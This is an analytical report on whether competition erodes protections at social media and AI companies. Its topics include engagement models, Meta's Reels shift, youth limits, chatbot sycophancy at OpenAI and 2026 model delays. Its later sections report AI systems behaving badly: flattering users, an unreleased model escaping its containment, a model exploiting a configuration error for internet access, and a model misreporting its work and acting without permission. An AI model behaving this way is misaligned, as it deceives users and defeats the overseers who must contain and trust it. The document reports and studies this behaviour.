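Both models assume that platforms earn money from attention. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by ads can profit from content that harms its users but keeps them on the platform longer. A subscription normally removes this incentive, because people will pay less for a service that makes them worse off.

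Ichihashi and Kim likewise find that platforms competing on price make their services non-addictive. But users aren't necessarily better off, because they have to pay. In the model, if the total time users spend on platforms is fixed and there are at least two platforms, users do better with free, somewhat addictive services than with non-addictive ones they pay for.

Subscriptions can also fail to remove the incentive to show harmful content when people value a service for other users' activity. In the online appendix to the 2024 model, harmful content may lead users to post and comment more, which makes the platform livelier and raises what everyone will pay. In the same appendix, a platform funded by ads may profit from both showing harmful posts and publicly removing some of them, if users like to see rule-breakers punished. Public removals are therefore weak evidence that a platform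 has given up engagement for user welfare.

An addictive rival may push a company to treat its users better. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app choosing between content that earns more now and content that keeps people satisfied. If users who leave for an addictive rival seldom come back, each departure costs the app more, so it may give up some immediate revenue to keep them. In this model, though, satisfaction matters only because it brings people back.

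### Where the lost time goes

A company that restrains itself loses the same advertising revenue whether its users switch to TikTok or go to bed. But only the time that goes to rivals would come back if the rivals restrained themselves too, so the argument about competition depends on where the time goes.

Economists use the term "diversion" for the share of an app's lost time that goes to a particular rival or activity. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, measured it by paying people to use Facebook or Instagram less. They recruited 6,268 American adults with Android phones in 2023, assigned each to a Facebook or an Instagram experiment, and offered a random half of each group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of that app. Another app on their phones recorded where the time went. Over the last three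 of the four weeks, the payments cut Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35, compared with people who got no offer.

| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browser | 10% | 18% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |

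The remaining time went to messaging, shopping and other apps. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, and "off the phone" includes time on computers and televisions.

YouTube and TikTok together picked up about 13% of the time Facebook lost and 29% of the time Instagram lost. On these figures, most of the time Meta would lose by restraining Instagram would not go to the two companies named in its settlement. A large share of the lost time was spent off the phone, which suggests that people's time on apps isn't fixed and that reality falls between Ichihashi and Kim's two cases.

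Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to separate it from Instagram, and they presented some of this research in the case. Meta did not pay for the paper. It wanted to show that it competed with almost everything people do with their free time, so high diversion to games, YouTube and sleep would help its case. The random assignment makes the basic comparison trustworthy, but the experiment covered only adults, and teenagers may be quicker to switch apps.

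Paying people to use an app less also differs from making the app less engaging. The payment gives them a reason to put the phone down, but if their feed becomes duller, they may look for a livelier one.

The toxic-content experiment that Cunningham questioned comes closer to real restraint. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment, covers 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of them, who weren't told when the hiding began. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and the number of ads they saw there fell by 27%.

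The same people spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 related websites that the extension did not change. Much of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit. Because the extension changed three sites at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from Facebook. Still, this is direct evidence that cleaning up a feed can lead people to spend more time on services that have not cleaned up theirs. The participants were heavy desktop users, recruited mostly through ads on Twitter, and six weeks is too short to show whether some would have come to prefer the cleaner feeds.

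The experiment also found that people who saw less toxic material wrote less of it themselves, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefited their readers, some of whom presumably use other platforms too. A company that loses advertising by reducing toxic material would therefore share some of the benefit with its rivals.

### Meta's answer to TikTok

Meta's response to TikTok is the best-documented case of a rival changing what a large platform offers. TikTok used an algorithm to pick short videos from strangers, so it didn't need users' friends to post anything. Instagram launched its own version, Reels, in August 2020. Zuckerberg testified at the FTC's antitrust trial in April 2025 that Meta's growth had slowed sharply as TikTok became popular.

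Meta then changed its main feeds. In July 2022, Zuckerberg told investors that about 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved Meta held a monopoly. By then, according to the ruling, people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends.

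This nearly reversed Facebook's 2018 promise to favor friends' conversations over passive video. Facebook had begun adding video back within months of that promise, so TikTok wasn't the only cause. But Reels and the speed of the change are both hard to explain without TikTok.

Zuckerberg's testimony fits this account, but Meta was accused of monopoly and benefited from describing a frightening rival. Meta's decision to rebuild two apps around a format that a competitor had made popular is better evidence.

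It is less clear whether the change made users worse off. People may enjoy strangers' videos more than their friends' posts. The low percentages also don't mean that Meta took friends' posts away, since total time could have grown through video while time spent on friends' posts stayed the same. The change shows that competition can overturn a company's stated view of what is good for its users, but it doesn't show that the earlier view was right.

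More serious allegations came in 2026, when the BBC reported accounts from a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at social media companies. According to *How Meta and TikTok turn user rage into revenue* (Lapienyte, 2026), they said Meta had told engineers to allow more "borderline" content, such as misogynistic posts and conspiracy theories, to compete with TikTok. If this is true, competition led Meta to weaken an existing protection, not just to copy a popular format. The companies denied wrongdoing. Lapienyte, who edits a technology news site and openly criticizes both companies, gives no figures for how much more of this content users saw.

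In the same report, insiders said TikTok gave priority to some complaints involving politicians to "avoid threats of regulation or bans". That motive has little to do with competition for users. Worry about governments, as well as rivals, can lead a company to neglect ordinary users' safety.

### Rules that bind every rival

A common rule removes the risk that one company loses users by acting alone, but only for the services it covers. In 2017, amid criticism in Chinese state media, Tencent set its own limits on its hit game *Honor of Kings*, allowing children under 12 one hour a day and older minors two. A child who had used up the hour could still open another company's game.

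In August 2021, China's regulator restricted everyone under 18 to one hour of online gaming, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. That is three hours in an ordinary week, compared with the seven or fourteen that Tencent's limits had allowed for one game. Because the rule applied to every company, none could gain by offering children more time in a licensed game.

The government had tried common rules before. Ichihashi and Kim note that since 2007 it had required games to reduce or stop rewards after a certain number of hours. Thailand and South Korea had also shut young players out of online games at night. These rules all limit total time, and the model predicts that under such limits game companies still have a reason to compete for as much of the permitted time as possible. The 2021 gaming rule also did not stop children from watching videos instead, so the games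 industry could still lose time to another industry.

Australia went further with social media, requiring platforms since December 10, 2025 to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. When the law took effect, it covered Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, so none of them could openly pick up the under-16 users that another turned away. It did not cover messaging apps or most games. In the American experiment, adults who cut down on Facebook spent more of the freed time on games than on any other kind of app, and Australian teenagers may also turn to games.

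Banchio and colleagues think such a law could also benefit adults. Suppose 37% of a platform's users are aware of the harm, and a tenth of all users are children, none of them aware. Removing the children raises the aware share to 41%, which in the invented example above is just enough to make restraint the better choice for a dominant platform with a rival. This would happen only in a market already close to the threshold, and only if children are less aware than adults.

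A rule that applies to every company can also be a bad one, and it removes the chance to see how users respond when companies make different choices. If TikTok had waited for a law in 2021, Meta could not have compared itself with a popular rival that gave younger teenagers private accounts. A rule that shuts children out of a service also gives the company less reason to make that service suitable for them.

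### When rivalry changed the decision

Executives can mention competition without evidence that it matters. Showing that a rival changed a decision requires finding a choice that the company would probably have made differently without the rival, and few of the known cases include one.

| Decision | Part played by rivals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reels and recommended video, from 2020 | Changed the product | Sworn testimony, and two apps rebuilt around TikTok's format |
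| Terms of Meta's 2026 settlement | Changed the terms | $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok |
| More borderline content at Meta | Allegedly weakened a protection | Insiders' accounts, which Meta denies |
| Private accounts for new Instagram users under 16, 2021 | May have made a protection easier to adopt | TikTok acted first, but a British code was also about to take effect |
| Lifting the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, 2020 | Invoked as a reason | An executive's email, with no estimate of lost users |

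With Reels, Meta copied a product. In the settlement, it agreed to restrictions but bargained over how long it would have to follow them while its rivals did not. These are the two clearest cases, and neither was a refusal to protect users. The alleged loosening of rules on borderline content would best support the fear of a race to the bottom, but accounts of it are disputed.

Competition isn't needed to explain several of Meta's best-documented refusals. The forecast that a private default would lose 1.5 million teenagers a year did not cover where they would go. When Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world", staff mentioned fewer visits in their summary but no competitor. A monopoly that sold ads would have had reason to make the same choices, since it would also lose money when people spent less time on their phones.

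Competition may still have influenced managers who didn't mention it, since those who expect every lost user to join TikTok don't have to write that down each time. But the diversion figures suggest that they would often be wrong, at least about adults. Companies with the data to check have published very little on where their users went after a protective change. Meta could help settle the question by reporting how much time teenagers spend on its apps before and after the new limits begin, and by paying for an independent panel that tracks their use of everything else.

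## Chatbots made less agreeable or less available

A company can make a chatbot less engaging by changing how it responds, how long conversations can last and who can use it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice moved people off a flattering version in 2025. It first withdrew an update within days. Later it replaced a popular model with a less warm one, then brought the old one back within a day when paying customers protested. Other companies have cut conversations short, removed sexual role-play or shut out minors, and some relaxed their limits within weeks.

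### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Training can produce it unintentionally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write replies to prompts, scores them on several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, so the model's behavior depends on how much each one counts.

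In an invented example, a user describes a poor business idea. A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality, and 40% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality, and 80% would approve. If w is the weight given to approval, the totals are

candid reply = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 43%. Two changes that each add 25 percentage points to w would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI suspects something similar happened in April 2025, when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

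Besides thumbs-up ratings, the problem also comes from models that companies train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Companies use these predictions as a reward when training chatbots. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, the maker of the rival chatbot Claude, which found that such models can favor a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one.

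Testing for return visits can have the same effect after training is over. If flattery brings people back, a company that builds many versions and keeps the one people return to most will tend to pick a flattering one. Retention is usually better evidence of welfare than minutes are, but here it is a poor guide, because someone may return every day either because the chatbot solves their problems or because it tells them they are a genius. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but that is true only of the users whose problems it solves.

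### The update that users preferred

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is the fullest account of what happened inside OpenAI. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the spring of 2025, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. They made many versions and ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

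Before a launch, OpenAI also has people chat with the model, in what it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway and finished the rollout on April 25. Users noticed the flattery at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late that Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

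OpenAI's posts largely confirm this. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it said it had weighed its testers' doubts against good results from users, followed the results, and made "the wrong call". The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

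Both versions may be accurate, because OpenAI also admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But those discussions make it harder to excuse OpenAI for not requiring models to take a sycophancy test before launch, especially as Anthropic had developed one in 2022. As a result, the people who distrusted HH had only an impression to set against a measured rise in return visits. Staff at social media companies are often in a similar position, with a figure for lost engagement but none for the benefit to users.

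OpenAI gave up a version that had brought more people back in tests when it withdrew HH. It did not publish the size of that gain, and by the Monday it was facing public ridicule, which might have driven away more people than the flattery attracted. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included HH's replacement, known internally as GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

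The more lasting change was to OpenAI's launch process. The company promised to let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. If it keeps that promise, good retention figures alone will no longer be enough to justify a launch.

### A cooler model and a protest

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, took his own life in April 2025 after months of using the chatbot. It had at times suggested a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

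OpenAI already had reason to doubt that more use was always a good sign. Its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced two studies with the MIT Media Lab, one of which followed 981 people for a month. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported that most users treated ChatGPT as a software tool. Among the top tenth by time spent, heavy use was correlated with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people, though lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

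In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less and was more likely to challenge delusions. According to OpenAI, it gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. Outside experts agreed it was safer. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory tested it with the campaign group Common Sense Media, praised its advice but said it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

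Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to adapt their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

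The compromise kept the safer model as the default, but many of the people who went back to GPT-4o did so because they were attached to it. The exception may therefore have covered a disproportionate share of the users the change was meant to protect.

OpenAI found a partial way around this in September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch to a more careful model for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. A subscriber could keep GPT-4o for a short story and get a different model for a message about despair. Some users objected to this too, and Turley was responding to their complaints.

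An update to GPT-5 in early October went further. OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations before and after the update and measured the share of replies that met its standards. That share rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health, so failures fell by about 95% and 90%, respectively. OpenAI warned that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80%. OpenAI evaluated its own model in both cases, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

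### Code orange and code red

GPT-5 seems to have had a commercial drawback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "code orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to it who spoke to the Times. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

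In the same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could now choose a friendlier or quirkier personality, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

The "code red" came on December 1, two weeks after Google released a new model, Gemini 3, to wide praise. Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists faster and more reliable answers, more personalization and a wider range of questions among the memo's aims. Another aim was "better use of user signals", a phrase central to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

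Readers often meet these messages mixed up with what other people made of them.

| Message | Reported contents | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| Code orange, October 2025 | Competitive pressure; the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users; 5% more daily users by year-end | That it wasn't connecting "emotionally" enough (The Decoder) |
| Code red, December 2025 | A surge of work on ChatGPT; speed, reliability and personalization; "better use of user signals"; delays to advertising and other projects | That Altman wanted more of the training data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic (Schechner and colleagues) |

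The reported parts of the two messages contain no instruction to make ChatGPT flatter people, and a company can add 5% to its daily users with faster answers or better image tools. But Turley's complaint about the safer model appeared beside a growth target, which suggests that executives thought the model's cooler tone was losing them users, though no published figure shows how many.

GPT-4o's training history also supports the Journal's reading of the code red. ChatGPT often shows people two replies and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI had used millions of these choices a day to train the model. One person who worked on it told the Journal that the effect on daily users was "a 'wow' bump". According to further passages from the article quoted by the blogger ziyunli, early versions trained heavily in this way did not improve much on tests of science or reasoning, and some staff had warned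 that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. So the method had made ChatGPT more popular but not much more capable, and the memo called for more effort in the same area.

Still, OpenAI could make "better" use of user signals without relying on them more heavily. After the April update, it had promised to revise how it used feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects.

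OpenAI described the code red as a management tool. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had declared others before, when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one thing (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, Bloomberg, 2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, likewise told Fortune that the code red would force the company to focus (Nolan, 2025). The delay to advertising fits this account, since a company that only wanted money quickly would probably not have postponed a new source of revenue.

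The timing and Altman's memo make it clear that Google helped prompt the code red, which changed what OpenAI's staff worked on. To tell whether the code red made ChatGPT more sycophantic, we would need scores on the same sycophancy test from before and after it.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI did not cite sycophancy or safety, or present the decision as a sacrifice for users' welfare, and it waited until it had little to lose by retiring the model.

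The 0.1% figure also makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was. Fortune (2026) calculated that it might be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of "hundreds of millions of users a day", which would make it at least 200,000. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and most users didn't pay. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom 100 million pay. If the proportion of paying users was similar in February, 0.1% of all users was 1.2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

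Overall use kept growing after ChatGPT became less agreeable, and OpenAI reported record numbers of daily and weekly users. But it missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and The Information reported that it was only approaching that number in July 2026. These totals rule out a collapse, but they don't isolate the effect of GPT-5's manner, because Google's improvement, new features and ordinary growth also affected them.

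Evidence on whether ChatGPT now treats people well is mixed. OpenAI found that giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety concerns in a person's conversations made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in everyday chats. This suggests that some protections don't make a chatbot less popular. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT in October 2026 and found that it failed in five areas. A report covered by the Los Angeles Times found that the system for warning parents about suicidal teenagers had failed to alert them (Chakarian, 2026).

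Sycophancy may also survive in less obvious forms. An internal OpenAI document leaked to the Times in November 2026 put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Model Behavior team warned that the chatbot could inflame users' emotions, analyze a situation before it knew enough, and give firm answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" Such an answer can tell users what they want to hear without praising them. OpenAI said it was developing a test for these conversations with mental health experts.

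On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which counts expected future income but gives less weight to income that comes later. Weekly users were a "proxy" that needed "a second step to turn into revenue", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. The change could reduce the pressure to win users by flattery, because a business that buys ChatGPT for its accountants wants correct answers. But Brockman also asked for projects that pay off in about six months, and if a protection drives users away, winning them back may take longer than that.

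### Bing, Replika and Character.AI

In three smaller cases, companies restricted conversations directly. The cases differ in what the company had to lose, which partly explains how long each restriction lasted.

| Service | Restriction | What prompted it | What the company risked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | 5 exchanges per conversation, 50 a day | Alarming replies in long chats | Little; most chats were short | Raised after four days; 30 and 300 by June |
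| Replika, February 2023 | No erotic role-play | Safety concerns and an Italian order | A feature people paid for | Restored for existing users in late March |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, regulators and parents | Under 10% of its users | Replaced with other features for teenagers |

Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a Times columnist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that very long ones could confuse the model. It said that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure doesn't show how many conversations the limit affected, since it also cut short many that would never have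 reached 50 messages.

Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limit in steps as it became more confident in the model. The limit was more a repair to a faulty product than a decision to accept less use. Microsoft wanted people to search with Bing, and a two-hour argument with the chatbot involved little searching.

Replika had far more to lose, because its app lets people create a chatbot friend or partner, and erotic role-play was part of the paid version. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop handling Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users everywhere found that their chatbots refused sexual conversation. The company said it was concerned about safety, though the timing suggests that the order also influenced the change.

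Some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight. In late March, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged how much the change had hurt people and let users return to the old version, but only if they had joined before February 1. The partial reversal fits the company's interests, because it kept the angriest subscribers while reducing the risk from new ones.

In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's language model, which some OpenAI employees thought was too risky. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, had tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Altman's October 2025 announcement lifted that ban for OpenAI's own product.

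Character.AI, where people chat with invented or imitated characters, made the most drastic of the three changes. Families had sued it over harm to their children, including a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours of chat a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

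The company said minors were under 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, which would put the direct loss below 2 million. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected some teenagers to leave, and said earlier safety measures had already driven many of them away. The loss could be smaller if teenagers pass as adults, or larger if some already had and the company undercounted minors as a result. Character.AI still accepted a forecast loss of users from its main product, which Instagram had declined to do over private accounts in 2020. It did so while facing lawsuits that a company of its size could hardly afford to lose.

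### Subscriptions and advertising

Most of a social network's revenue grows with the time people spend on it, but a chatbot's revenue often doesn't. Every reply uses computing power, so if two subscribers each pay $20 a month, one who talks for five hours a day is less profitable than one who asks a few questions a week. This gives a chatbot company a reason, which Facebook never had, to keep conversations short.

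But subscriptions also give companies a reason to encourage attachment. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for 20 months and pays $400, at $20 a month. If a warmer personality cuts cancellations to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $500, even if subscribers spend no more time chatting each month. Subscribers may refuse to pay for a service that makes them worse off, but only if they recognize the harm. Someone who believes that a chatbot is the only one who understands them may be the last to cancel. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it did so for paying customers.

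Advertising gives chatbot companies the same incentive to hold people's attention that social media companies have with their feeds. Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Gizmodo, but OpenAI began showing ads to some American users in February 2026 and said in December that this business was growing fast. The company argues that clearly labeled ads can help people who are about to buy something. The ads also help OpenAI pay to serve more than a billion users, most of whom pay nothing.

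Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. It reasoned that ads would reward longer and more frequent conversations, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It left open the possibility of changing this policy, but promised to explain any change.

The decision cost Anthropic some potential revenue. The company did not estimate how much, but it was probably much less than OpenAI would have lost. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, has far fewer free users to show ads to, and sells to companies that would not want advertising near their work. It also promoted the decision in a Super Bowl commercial that mocked ads in chatbots. Constantin notes that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, so doing without ads has not kept it from growing. The company's stated reason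 may still be sincere, but because the choice cost it little, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its paying customers preferred flattery.

### Harm that an average can't show

Social media probably does a little harm to many people and serious harm to some. With chatbots, the known harm is concentrated in a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Many people in the first group would have been ill anyway, so the figures don't measure harm ChatGPT caused. Some mental health professionals think OpenAI understates the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

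Ordinary product tests are bad at detecting this. Suppose a company tries a new version on 10,000 people, and the share with signs of psychosis rises from 0.07% to 0.1%. That is ten people instead of seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 800 million users, the same rise would affect 240,000 more people. The company might even mistake the harm for success, because people with delusions about their chatbot tend to return to it every day. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no measure of distress to weigh against the return visits.

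When harm is concentrated among a few users, a company can protect them without reducing overall use much. OpenAI can send a single message to a more careful model and leave the rest of the conversation alone, whereas Facebook could not make its feed calmer without changing it for everyone. But the company must recognize who is at risk, which usually means scanning private conversations and guessing users' ages.

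### Adults who lose something they value

Restrictions on chatbots can also hurt the people who use them. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote that they relied on their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Krueger worried about these users' dependence, but they also had the most to lose if the companion disappeared. Some of Krueger's colleagues argued at the time that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI now similarly promises to treat "adults like adults" and to cut down on preachy replies and needless refusals.

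The argument is stronger for chatbots than for feeds, because a companion's personality is much of what its users pay for, while few people would miss a ranking formula. Some personal use also doesn't look like dependence. The Times found a couple in their forties who ask ChatGPT to mediate their arguments because it slows the conversation down. A chatbot that referred them to a counselor whenever they mentioned a quarrel would be useless to them.

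Users' own reports can't establish how much good a companion does, for the same reason that thumbs-up ratings couldn't reveal the problem with HH. People who feel better after each conversation may still be lonelier after a year. Studies link heavy use to loneliness, but they don't show that taking the chatbot away would help, and taking it away suddenly has its own risks. Companies could easily reduce those risks by giving notice. Replika's users got no notice, and neither did GPT-4o's users in August 2025. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice when it retired the model for good.

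## Delayed and restricted AI models

An AI company can also hold back a whole model by training it later, offering it to fewer people or never releasing it. It then gives up time, revenue or capability instead of minutes of chat, and most of the people it protects are not its customers. While a flattering chatbot harms the person using it, a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who may never have used a chatbot and can't reward the company by staying with it.

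In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back for days to months. Neither seems to have lost its place among the leading companies, and the announced delays probably did little to slow AI as a whole.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own systems first. About two months later, on June 9, it released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

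Part of the restriction was still in place when Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in November. The two shared the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

A company has an interest in calling its own product dangerously powerful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. If rivals were progressing along that trend, Anthropic could hold the model back for two months and still release it long before they caught up. The delay meant giving up an unknown amount of revenue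 from general sales, but Anthropic probably kept its lead.

### OpenAI's training pauses and a scrapped model

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after accidents. In August an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and the company stopped training its most capable models again. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

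On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. It was also better at finishing difficult work without help, which made both faults more dangerous.

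Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was a substantial decision, because OpenAI had a more capable model and a launch date. But customers waited only about two to six weeks longer than planned, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the successor second in the world. The decision was also partly ordinary quality control, since a business can't rely on an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, as Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

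吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, notes that OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, at its predecessor's price and with output that Anthropic said was over 30% faster. Sonnet is a mid-range model, so it was hardly a substitute for the one OpenAI had withheld, and Anthropic gave it cybersecurity safeguards it had previously reserved for stronger models.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, have no well-documented equivalent. Google and Meta had similar accidents that summer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). These companies may have held models back quietly, since a company can postpone a launch unnoticed if it never announced a date.

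### Anthropic's decisions in November

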